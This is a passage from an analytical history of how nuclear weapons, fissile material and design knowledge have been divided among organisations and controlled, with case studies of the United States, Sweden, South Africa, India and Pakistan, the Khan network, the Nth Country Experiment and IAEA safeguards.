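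Civilian custody did not restrain the president in either period. Truman kept the bombs from the military in 1948 and released some to it in 1951 without consulting the Commission.

### Locks inside the weapon

Custody became a problem again from 1957, when the United States planned to supply nuclear warheads for its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles, although American law required it to keep custody of the warheads. The Defense Department took custody to mean that nobody could obtain a weapon without proper permission except by an act of force.

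When a weapon did not have to be launched quickly, an American soldier could hold back an essential part, such as a capsule or an arming plug, until the order came, as the AEC's civilian custodians had done earlier. This was too slow for weapons on fifteen-minute alert, so control of some missiles depended on an agreement with the host country and on an American who had to take part in the launch. Members of the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy doubted that such arrangements amounted to custody. In 1960 Representative Chet Holifield accepted that a weapon on a guarded aircraft might still be in American custody while the aircraft was on the ground, but thought that the United States lost possession once an allied aircraft took off with the weapon.

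A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in NATO in June 1962, and by 1968 officials were having them installed at some storage sites in the Pacific. With the locks, a crew could have the complete weapon beside them, or loaded on an aircraft, but could not use it without the code, which a distant headquarters could send as quickly as any other message.

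The coded lock restored some of what civilian custody had provided in 1948. It guards against use by a thief, an ally or a disobedient crew, and doesn't slow a proper order much. But it cannot stop a bad order from someone entitled to send the code, whereas a custodian could hesitate or ask questions. By 1960 custodians had little room to do even that, because the AEC's rules required them to hand over their weapons at once on receiving a written order with the correct code word.

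The lock concentrates control in the president and a few headquarters if only they have the codes. If commanders receive the codes in advance, the lock protects against outsiders and junior staff but not against those commanders. The AEC, a separate organisation, no longer had any part in the decision.

### The present division

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Its weapons work passed through two successor agencies to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress created in 1999 as a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. Medalia lists the NNSA's tasks as research, production, transport between sites, dismantlement and all maintenance except minor work. The armed services have custody of the deployed weapons and operate the aircraft, missiles and submarines.

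This division still restrains the military, though slowly. The services cannot design or build a new warhead on their own. They have to persuade the NNSA, a civilian agency with its own budget, which Congress can refuse to fund. They also depend on the NNSA for major repairs and for parts that wear out, so a prolonged refusal would gradually reduce the usable arsenal. However, the Defense Department has a strong position on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint body that coordinates the work. In 2010 it supplied three of the council's four members, counting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the fourth was the head of the NNSA.

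The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could not delay an order to use weapons already in service. It has no custodians at missile silos, no nuclear capsules to withhold and no say in the order. Its administrator reports through the secretary of energy to the president, who also commands the armed forces.

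## 1949–2004: the divided programmes of Sweden, South Africa, India and Pakistan

Sweden, South Africa, India and Pakistan all began nuclear weapons work with far less money and fewer scientists than the United States had, and each divided the work among more than one organisation. Sweden stopped before building a weapon, South Africa completed six and then dismantled them, and India and Pakistan still have arsenals. In each country the organisations answered to the same government, so no control within the state was independent of that government. Dividing the work still affected how fast it went and who could misuse it.

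### Sweden: a company for plutonium, an institute for the bomb

Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Swedish military asked its new research institute, FOA, to study atomic weapons. FOA's main task was to find out how Sweden could protect itself, but from the start it also looked into making a bomb. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civilian nuclear power. The state owned four-sevenths of it, and 24 industrial firms owned the rest.

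Most of what follows comes from the historian Thomas Jonter. For *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* (2002), he used the company's closed archives and interviewed eight people who had taken part. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate paid for the study because it wanted to show the IAEA that all weapons work had ended, so it had an interest in the findings. However, Jonter also reports things that embarrass the Swedish state.

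On 28 December 1949 FOA and the company signed an agreement promising "close and confidential collaboration". Each would do paid research for the other, and in a serious military situation the company would make its resources available to FOA. If Sweden decided to build weapons, the company would do everything up to the production of weapons-grade plutonium. FOA would turn the plutonium into metal and design the weapon. Sweden never gave any organisation the job of manufacturing weapons, so it never had to settle who would have custody of them.

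This arrangement was meant to save scarce people and equipment. Jonter writes that nobody intended it to draw a clear line between civilian and military work. FOA passed some of its uranium research to the company, which also hired most of FOA's nuclear physicists in July 1950.

The arrangement suited a government that didn't want to decide whether to build a bomb. In 1956 parliament launched a power programme based on Swedish uranium and on reactors that used heavy water, which let them run on unenriched uranium. The same reactors could make weapons-grade plutonium if run differently, and the company wanted plutonium anyway, as reactor fuel. Sweden could therefore move towards a bomb for years without committing itself to one.

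The two organisations worked together poorly. In April 1955 FOA proposed closer cooperation on plutonium, with a joint contact group, to avoid duplicating work. The company showed little interest. Only its senior managers knew the weapons work in detail, and most of its engineers wanted to build power stations. Neither side knew how far the other had got. The company separated its first visible plutonium, about 1.5 milligrams, in 1955. A chemist who had worked with FOA later said that FOA had already separated a tiny amount in 1954.

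### Parliament's limit on research

In 1958 FOA proposed two research programmes, one that would lead to a weapon and one that would study protection against nuclear attack. Parliament funded the protection programme and rejected the weapon programme, on the understanding that Sweden could still choose to build weapons later.

This limit was hard to enforce because anyone who studies protection has to learn a good deal about what a weapon does. The permitted programme included experiments with plutonium. Jonter concluded in an earlier study that FOA's technical and cost estimates for a weapon went further than parliament had allowed.

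The question came up again in 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson claimed that Sweden had designed its civilian programme to serve a secret bomb project. *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that the defence research authority had confirmed setting off ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972. The authority said that it had been testing how ordinary explosives affected plutonium, and that the plutonium itself had not detonated. Even so, Sweden had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty four years before these experiments.

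The government asked Olof Forssberg, head of the legal secretariat at the defence ministry, to investigate. He rejected nearly all of Larsson's account and concluded that the civilian programme had come first and the military plans had adapted to it. Forssberg was hardly an independent investigator, since his ministry was responsible for FOA, but the decisions about money and reactors support his account more than Larsson's.

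### How civilian costs ended the Swedish option

In 1955 FOA expected power reactors to provide plutonium cheaply. In January 1958 the company reported that a separate reactor, used only for weapons plutonium, would be better both technically and economically. Most of its later studies, the last in 1964, reached the same conclusion. The government would have had to approve a separate reactor as an openly military project.

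The two organisations also disagreed over who should pay for plants that only a weapons programme urgently needed. At a meeting in October 1960 the company's managing director, Harry Brynielsson, said there was no civilian need for a Swedish heavy-water plant, since the United States sold heavy water more cheaply for peaceful use. He also objected to the company paying the whole 60 million crowns for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. FOA's head of physics replied that the defence budget was unlikely to cover that sum either, though FOA might help to fund a pilot project. Here the division did slow the programme, because each organisation could leave the other to pay.

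Some evidence supports Larsson. In January 1962 the engineering firm ASEA advised against the company's plan for a smaller core in the Marviken power reactor, partly because the larger core would matter if Sweden ever wanted to use the plant for weapons. Military considerations were therefore part of the advice on a civilian reactor, even if they didn't decide the programme's direction.

Foreign supply had more influence. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* describes how the United States tried to keep nuclear materials and know-how away from Sweden in the first years after the war. From 1956 the United States sold them to Sweden on condition that they were used only for peaceful purposes. When American prices for enriched uranium fell, Swedish industry lost interest in reactors that ran on domestic uranium. By 1964 military planners saw that the Marviken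 reactor, which they had considered the best source of plutonium, would probably use imported enriched uranium. The supplier would then have the right to inspect the reactor, which ruled out using its plutonium for weapons.

The military leadership complained in 1965 that civilian planners no longer took a possible bomb into account, and it wanted about 50 million crowns for preparatory construction and stores of raw material. The government refused FOA's request for research to support this policy in the 1966 budget, and parliament agreed, which effectively ended the plans. Cost alone doesn't explain the refusal, since a study group had estimated in 1962 that 100 weapons would take 5 per cent of the defence budget over ten years, or 2.7 per cent over fifteen. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, and the two organisations continued joint plutonium research, mainly on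 protection, until 1972.

Accounts differ on how close Sweden came to a bomb. Stockholm University's profile page *Thomas Jonter* summarises the historian's 2016 book as showing that Sweden was very close to building one in the 1960s. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, notes that by 1969 Sweden had most of the plants it needed but lacked one for reprocessing. Both can be true if "close" refers to the design. In 1960 the company's head of chemistry thought a reprocessing plant would take nine months to plan and two and a half years to build. FOA meanwhile had 130 grams of plutonium for its experiments with one research reactor, far too little for a weapon, so even with a finished design Sweden would have had to wait about three years for enough plutonium.

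AB Atomenergi followed its civilian interests, which deprived the military of its cheapest source of plutonium, although the company never refused to make it. The government owned most of the company and could presumably have overruled it or paid for a military reactor. The American right of inspection was closer to independent control, because no Swedish minister could end it and keep the fuel.

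### South Africa: the handover to Armscor

In South Africa, the organisations that enriched the uranium also built the first nuclear devices. The state's Atomic Energy Board did nuclear research near Pretoria, and in 1970 the government created a Uranium Enrichment Corporation on the neighbouring site. The two merged in 1982 to form the Atomic Energy Corporation. According to Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the Corporation and led the dismantling of the weapons, the pilot enrichment plant delivered its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. The plant also made fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for the Koeberg power station.

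Officials in South Africa, a mining country, first studied nuclear explosives for use in construction. The minister of mines approved preliminary work in 1971, and the head of government approved development and a test site in 1974. Stumpf says the aim officially became military only in about 1977. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives other dates. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, and IAEA officials put the decision to build a deterrent in 1974, while officials of Armscor, the state arms company, put it in October 1978. The date affects the reputation of Stumpf's own organisation, because a later date would mean that its scientists spent the early years on a civilian project.

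In 1977, South Africa's atomic energy bodies completed a first device for a test in the Kalahari desert, though it did not yet have its uranium. The superpowers noticed the preparations that August, and the government abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure. A second device followed in 1978 and received its uranium in November 1979.

In 1979 the South African government gave Armscor the main job of designing and building the weapons. Armscor opened a new facility in 1981 and took over the existing hardware. The atomic energy bodies kept the enrichment plant, supplied the uranium and helped with calculations and radiation safety. Armscor finished its first device in December 1982 and then built less than one a year, in line with the plant's capacity to supply uranium. The atomic energy bodies never refused to deliver uranium, but their capacity to produce it set the pace. In September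 1985 the head of government limited the programme to seven devices, and Armscor completed six.

South African officials have said that Armscor kept each finished device in two parts in separate vaults, and that nobody could bring the parts together without codes from several office-holders. Stumpf does not describe this arrangement. If it worked as reported, this form of threshold control would have prevented a lone thief or disobedient officer from using a device, but it offered little protection against an order from the top because the code-holders all served the same government. The official strategy was to keep the capability secret, reveal it privately to powers such as the United States if South Africa came under threat, and consider a public test if that failed to bring help, but the government never went beyond the first step.

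American pressure had less effect in South Africa than in Sweden. In 1976 Washington stopped supplying fuel for the South African research reactor, and South Africa later made replacement fuel in the same pilot plant that enriched uranium for weapons. Stumpf argues that this cut-off and later financial penalties ended the United States' remaining influence and pushed the government towards the bomb. As a former insider, he has reason to blame foreigners for the decision. But the cut-off could not stop a country that was about to enrich its own uranium, whereas Sweden had no enrichment plant and a strong commercial reason to keep buying enriched uranium.

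### Taking the South African weapons apart

De Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle the weapons. The threat on the country's borders was receding, and he wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He put the Corporation, Armscor and the defence force on one steering committee under Stumpf and appointed a retired academic to audit the process. The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990. Staff began dismantling the first device in July 1990 and had almost finished a year later.

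South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991. The last weapons uranium went back to the Corporation on the night of 5 September, eleven days before the country signed its safeguards agreement, so by the time inspectors came, all the material was with the organisation that had made it. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until March 1993.

The IAEA had to check that South Africa had declared all of its uranium. Inspectors spent 21 months comparing the enrichment plant's operating records with its output. Their hardest problem was the waste, because nobody had precisely measured the contents of more than 270 cylinders of leftover uranium, which contained far more of the fissile isotope than the weapons material did. The agency's General Conference accepted the result in September 1993.

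South African History Online reports that the government destroyed about 12,000 documents on the programme. Later commentators have said this was meant to stop any successor government from rebuilding the weapons. It also removed evidence of who had made which decisions. The IAEA could still reach a conclusion because the enrichment plant had kept production records, as any industrial plant would, and because South Africa let inspectors visit almost anywhere. If the weapon builders had also made the uranium and destroyed the records of both, the IAEA would have had far less evidence.

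Dividing the work among separate organisations did not make South Africa's programme harder to stop. One president ended it in under two years, and the organisation that had made the weapons material led the shutdown. The programme's small size must have helped. Stumpf puts its total cost below 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

### India: one department for material and design

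India made one civilian body, the Department of Atomic Energy, responsible for both the material and the design of the nuclear part of the weapon. The department has answered directly to the prime minister since 1954. According to Medalia's survey, the reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment facilities that experts link to the weapons programme come under two of the department's research centres. One of these, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai, led the design of the device that India exploded in 1974.

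The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), part of the Ministry of Defence, contributed non-nuclear components and later developed missiles. The armed forces had almost no part in the early decisions. India kept the military out by giving the two most important stages to the same civilians, which concentrated knowledge in the Department. India later placed many of its power reactors under IAEA safeguards and kept others outside them, but the Department continued to run both groups.

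Only the separate storage of weapon parts could restrain their use. Outside analysts have long believed that in peacetime the Department held the fissile cores, DRDO held the other warhead components, and the armed forces held the aircraft and missiles. India has never published the details, so this belief depends largely on interviews and officials' remarks. If it is right, an Indian commander in the 1990s was much like an American one in 1948, who had bombers but had to get the bombs from civilians. The prime minister could still order all three organisations to assemble a weapon. In 2003 the government announced that only a political council under the prime minister could authorise nuclear use.

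Newer weapons make this storage arrangement harder to keep. India has developed missiles that travel in sealed canisters, which suit warheads that are already fitted. In November 2018 the government announced that the submarine *Arihant* had completed its first deterrence patrol. A submarine at sea cannot collect cores from a civilian vault, so any usable weapons it carries must already be complete. Both developments suggest that physical separation now covers a smaller part of the arsenal, as happened when American weapons moved onto alert bombers and submarines. They do not prove how many warheads India keeps assembled, and a submarine may still need a code from shore before it can fire.

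### Pakistan: two rival laboratories

Pakistan set up two organisations that each came to work on both fissile material and weapons. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission began the programme in the early 1970s and started designing a weapon. In 1976 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto moved uranium enrichment from the commission to a new laboratory under Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist. The laboratory later became Khan Research Laboratories.

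Khan had worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. There he saw designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and he took copies and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

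The two organisations still needed each other to produce enriched uranium, since the Commission prepared the uranium gas that Khan's centrifuges enriched. They competed in other work. Khan's laboratory began its own weapon design, the Commission built a reactor to make plutonium, and each developed missiles. After Pakistan's tests in May 1998, both claimed much of the credit. Pakistani leaders had some reason to like the competition, because a second team may succeed if the first fails and gives ministers another opinion.

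However, as with the duplicate American plants and laboratories, a second team makes it easier to get round a refusal by the first. It also creates a second place from which the technology can leak. If each organisation independently has a 10 per cent chance of selling its secrets, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

### The Khan network

Export controls prevented Pakistan from openly buying many of the parts it needed, so Khan built a group of foreign suppliers, middlemen and front companies experienced in hiding where goods were going. From the late 1980s, he and members of this group also sold to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya bought the most, including centrifuge parts and documents for a nuclear weapon design, which it handed over after renouncing its programme in December 2003.

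Khan's autonomy helped him at each step. Bhutto had freed the laboratory from ordinary bureaucracy so it could move quickly. It had its own money and bought in secret, and an auditor who questioned a strange invoice could have endangered the national programme. The guards were there to keep outsiders away and had little reason to check what the laboratory's director sent out. Khan also had the designs, a stock of used equipment and the contacts in one place. The Commission could not have stopped a sale, because the buyers needed nothing from it that Khan's group couldn't supply or find elsewhere.

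In October 2003 officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Khan later took back the confession and said he had protected others.

How much A. Q. Khan's superiors knew about his nuclear sales is still disputed. If they knew nothing, the sales show what a laboratory can do when nobody checks it. If senior officers approved some of the sales, they were part of the problem, and more supervision by them would not have helped. The dealings with North Korea are the hardest to explain as a private business, because Pakistan's armed forces were getting missiles from there at the same time. The sales to Libya look more private, since much of the equipment came from workshops outside Pakistan.

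Pakistan had begun to change the system before the network became public. In 2000 it created the National Command Authority, which Medalia describes as its main decision-making body for nuclear weapons. One of the Authority's committees deals with the use of weapons, and another has technical, financial and administrative control over every organisation that develops them, including the Commission and Khan's laboratory. The Strategic Plans Division, under a director general from the Army, handles daily management. Khan lost the leadership of his laboratory in 2001.

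These reforms gave the state a much better chance of noticing missing equipment or unexplained purchases. The sales still continued for a time because the network already had stock and factories abroad. Its business with Libya went on for more than two years after Khan lost his post.

The Authority also put both laboratories under one superior in practice as well as on paper. The original rules made the head of government its chair. General Musharraf, who had seized power in 1999, took the chair as chief executive and kept it after becoming president. His successor returned it to the prime minister in November 2009. The Authority was a check on directors like Khan, but Musharraf could therefore lead the army and chair it at the same time.

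### The four programmes compared

| Country | Who made the material | Who designed the weapon | Who held the parts | Who stood above them | What the division changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | AB Atomenergi, in small amounts | FOA | Nobody, as Sweden built no weapon | Government and parliament | Joint work was slow, and civilian costs decided the reactors |
| South Africa | Atomic energy bodies | The same bodies until 1979, then Armscor | Armscor, reportedly in separate vaults | Head of government | Uranium supply set the pace, and plant records helped inspectors |
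| India | Department of Atomic Energy | The Department, with parts from DRDO | Reportedly the Department, DRDO and the armed forces separately | Prime minister | The military could not act alone while the parts stayed apart |
| Pakistan | Khan Research Laboratories and the Atomic Energy Commission | Both | Military-led management under the National Command Authority since 2000 | Head of government, at times a general | Rivalry gave the state a second route and Khan room to sell |

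Only the reported arrangements in South Africa and India divided custody in a way that could stop someone acting alone from using a weapon. All the programmes except India's separated material production from weapon design at some stage, but this mainly affected speed and cost, because each government could order the producer to supply the designers.

### Does management decide success?

Another explanation of why some programmes succeed is how leaders treat their scientists. Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, studied weapons projects in countries including Iraq, China and Yugoslavia. At least half of the projects that began after 1970 failed for good, and most of the successful ones took far longer than expected. Hymans argues that rulers in developing countries often cause these failures and delays by interfering in ways that undermine the professionalism of their scientists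 and engineers.

Hymans's contrasting case is China, where Mao Zedong gave the bomb high priority and left its management to Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser who could draw on his staff's nationalism and professional pride. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they did not produce one. In an interview with Keck (2012), published as *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, Hymans called it striking that a technology of the 1940s remained so difficult for so many states. A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) accepts that the book illustrates the value of good management, and notes that Hymans has a far more ambitious aim, a general theory of how efficient weapons projects are.

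South Africa fits his argument fairly well. It had a device with enriched uranium about five years after the head of government approved development in 1974, or eight years after the first studies. Its leaders set modest technical goals and, according to Stumpf, mostly left the engineers to meet them. India fits partly, because its scientists had unusual freedom and direct access to the prime minister.

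Sweden's programme doesn't test the theory, because no government ever ordered its organisations to build a weapon. They quarrelled over money and repeated each other's work, which looks like poor management, but it would be wrong to count the programme as a failed project, since the lack of a weapon was a political choice rather than an inability to build one.

Pakistan is the hardest case to classify. Bhutto gave Khan the kind of freedom that Hymans thinks is productive, but he did so by taking work away from an existing professional organisation, which looks like the interference Hymans warns against. A fair test would have to rate the management without knowing how the project ended, because knowing that Pakistan got the bomb makes it easy to call the decision good management.

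The freedom that helped Khan's laboratory in Pakistan produce enriched uranium also helped him sell the means of producing it, a harm that a measure of efficiency leaves out. A government could perhaps give scientists technical freedom and still audit their purchases and exports, as Pakistan has tried to do since 2000. That approach is compatible with Hymans's emphasis on professionalism.

These four programmes cannot show whether dividing the work makes a country less likely to build weapons. The countries also differed in their enemies, forms of government and access to foreign help, any of which could explain the outcomes. Three of the four built weapons, but programmes that got far are more likely to be well known and therefore to be included here. Secrecy also makes the evidence uneven. Jonter had access to a company archive, while much of the South African record no longer exists and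 outsiders' knowledge of Indian storage is partly guesswork.

The evidence on custody is even weaker. No officer or official in South Africa, India or Pakistan is publicly known to have tried to use a nuclear weapon without permission, so nobody can tell whether keeping the parts under separate custody would have stopped an attempt.

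## 1957–2026: controlling nuclear material rather than weapon design

Sweden's plans for a bomb suffered when its civilian reactors came to depend on American uranium, because the United States could inspect how Sweden used it. The Belfer Center recounts how the IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over the inspection of civilian nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then widened that role. Governments never built a comparable system for controlling knowledge of weapon design.

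### Why control settled on material

Obtaining nuclear material was the hardest stage of building a weapon and was easy to detect, whereas weapon design was hard to control. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that the basic principles of design, widely known for decades, "cannot be controlled", and that a dedicated research programme could work out the engineering details. It also saw little use in strict export limits on advanced computers, because a first weapon could be built without such computers.

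Nuclear material is also easier to track than knowledge. An inspector can weigh plutonium, seal it in a container and return later to check that it is still there. Someone can copy a weapon design without removing the original, so its owner may never notice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes a similar case for controlling AI chips, which are physical and countable, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share.

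After India's nuclear test in 1974, several industrial countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit sales of reactors, enrichment systems and plants that separate plutonium. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this made it very difficult to buy a complete plant for producing weapons material. Some states instead bought components that also had ordinary industrial uses and built the equipment themselves. When Iraq's nuclear progress came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, the group, by then 27 countries, extended its controls to many of those components.

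### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy about weapon design gave. Analysts had begun to write about an "Nth country", meaning whichever state got the bomb next. The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

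The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving documents. The experiment began in spring 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations" even if that nation built only a few.

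They could read anything in the open literature, including unclassified reports in the laboratory's library, and could ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They held security clearances because American law made any weapon design they produced secret from the start, but they had to avoid classified information. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They were told that their imaginary country could afford only one kind of fissile material.

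The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three and ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test". Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, later told the physicists their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The expected explosion was of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. Officially, the laboratory allowed the public to know only that the team had used unclassified sources and had succeeded. The detailed conclusions are still secret.

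The report apparently contained enough detail for a machine shop to make the device, but nobody built it, so the experiment could not show how many attempts a real workshop would have needed. Frank warned that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later argued that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues. Dobson and Selden had shown that they could design the device on paper without such colleagues.

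They also did not have to produce any plutonium. The report estimated that a typical plutonium plant would cost $60 million, employ several hundred people and cost about $10 million a year to run. Producing the material would therefore have taken far more people and money than the design, which three people could do.

The result is weaker evidence about an average team. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and outsiders cannot judge how much that helped because the section of their report on possible security leaks, there and in published work, is censored. But one success was enough to show that classification was not a reliable barrier, and a state with more people and time would have had better odds.

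### How inspectors account for material

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A plant's operator keeps records, the state reports its totals to the IAEA, and inspectors check those totals. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, take their own measurements and compare the results with the operator's records. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits.

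For each period, the inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, and subtract what left and the closing stock. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". In a reactor, this mostly means counting fuel assemblies. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases are harder to check because every measurement has some error.

Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, and the balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 8 kg. If inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 26 kg. A loss of 8 kg, the amount that concerns the IAEA, could therefore go unnoticed. More frequent stocktaking helps, and so do cameras, because a thief who takes too little to show up in the balance still has to carry the material out.

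The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses in manufacture and is not the minimum a weapon could contain. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal weapon parts.

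| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days if already metal, 1–3 months if still in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235, the fissile form | 7–10 days if already metal, 1–3 weeks if a pure compound |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times affect how often inspectors need to visit. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. An advisory group proposed the original numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

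The conversion times assume, pessimistically, that the state has already built the necessary workshops and has made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. This is a sensible precaution because the agency would probably not see such work. It also means that the warning may be as short as a week if a state has separated its weapons research from its civilian plants and finished that research first.

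In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. The agency can draw this conclusion only for a state that has accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and another 63 that had the protocol but were still under evaluation by the agency.

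Safeguards are most limited in states that already have nuclear weapons. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors check only particular facilities and materials, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose what to offer for inspection and can later withdraw material. Even a state without nuclear weapons can remove declared material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine.

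### Weapons work without nuclear material

A team that designs a weapon on computers, or tests its non-nuclear parts, may never handle uranium or plutonium, and the IAEA then has much less power to investigate. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, who was head of the IAEA, saying in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". He reported the next year that the agency's legal authority was limited without some link to nuclear material.

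According to the Congressional Research Service, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not have to show that a site is linked to nuclear material before asking to visit it, but member states dispute how far the agency's rights extend at sites that may hold no such material. The IAEA's board is more likely to approve a special inspection at a site that is closely connected to nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* records that some states have gone further and challenged the agency's authority to check for undeclared material at all.

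There are reasonable arguments for and against inspecting weapons research. The treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and an inspector who ignores weapons research will miss some of the best evidence of intent. But much of that research resembles conventional military work, and few governments want foreigners inspecting their missile and explosives laboratories because of a suspicion. The treaty's members are also responsible for judging whether a state has kept the treaty as a whole, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026) notes, while the IAEA verifies only the safeguards agreement.

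A special agreement can widen the IAEA's mandate, as the 2015 deal with Iran did for some weapons-related activities. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained in June that an IAEA report on Iran still left out sites linked to such activities. But if a government keeps weapon designers and material producers in separate organisations, routine inspections generally cover only the producers.

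### Shared ownership and sealed machines

Some arrangements are meant to give countries enriched uranium without teaching them how to enrich it. Urenco began as an attempt to share both the plants and the know-how. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and placed the company under a joint committee of the three governments. The committee must agree unanimously on important matters such as passing the technology to another country, so each government can block an export. This makes Urenco a case of independent control.

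That veto covered official decisions and did not stop A. Q. Khan from taking centrifuge designs while he worked for a Dutch subcontractor. The three governments had divided the authority to share the technology, but engineers, translators and suppliers still had to see parts of it to do their jobs.

Later arrangements restricted the know-how more tightly. Since 2006 a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, has designed and made the centrifuges. Urenco and the French nuclear company now called Orano each own half of it. Another treaty brought France under the same kind of government supervision. The firm supplies plants in France and New Mexico on "black box" terms, under which the operator runs the centrifuges but may not look inside them or learn how to make them.

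Sealing the machines protects the supplier's knowledge, but a government that seized the plant could keep running them and take the output. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that operators could, in theory, convert a centrifuge plant to weapons-grade production more easily than older types of plant. The supplier would have more power later, when machines failed and the government could not replace them. Until then, stopping such production would depend on inspectors noticing the conversion and other governments responding.

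The IAEA's fuel bank goes further by offering fuel to countries that have no enrichment plant. The agency owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor, and stores it at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. The store opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett. A state whose safeguards record is in order can buy from the bank if its commercial supply fails for political or other exceptional reasons.

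A common argument for building a national enrichment plant is that foreign suppliers might cut off a country's fuel. The bank addresses this risk, but its stock is small, and a country would still need a manufacturer to turn the uranium into fuel for its reactor. A reserve in Kazakhstan also will not dissuade a government that wants an enrichment plant for prestige or as a weapons option. Many developing states resisted fuel-bank proposals because they feared having to give up the right to enrich, though the final terms do not require this.

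### Drawing the line in India and Tennessee

India and the United States both had to decide which parts of their nuclear programmes were civilian after building them. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities. Its March 2006 plan was to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, operating or under construction, under permanent IAEA safeguards by 2014. The plan excluded the other eight, as well as the fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civilian.

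The reactors on either side of this line were often of the same design. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its ban on trade with India. Supporters of the deal pointed out that inspectors would see far more of India's programme than before. Critics such as the physicists Zia Mian and M. V. Ramana replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. Inspectors can confirm that none of the imported uranium is diverted, but they have no authority over what India does with the domestic uranium it no longer needs for electricity.

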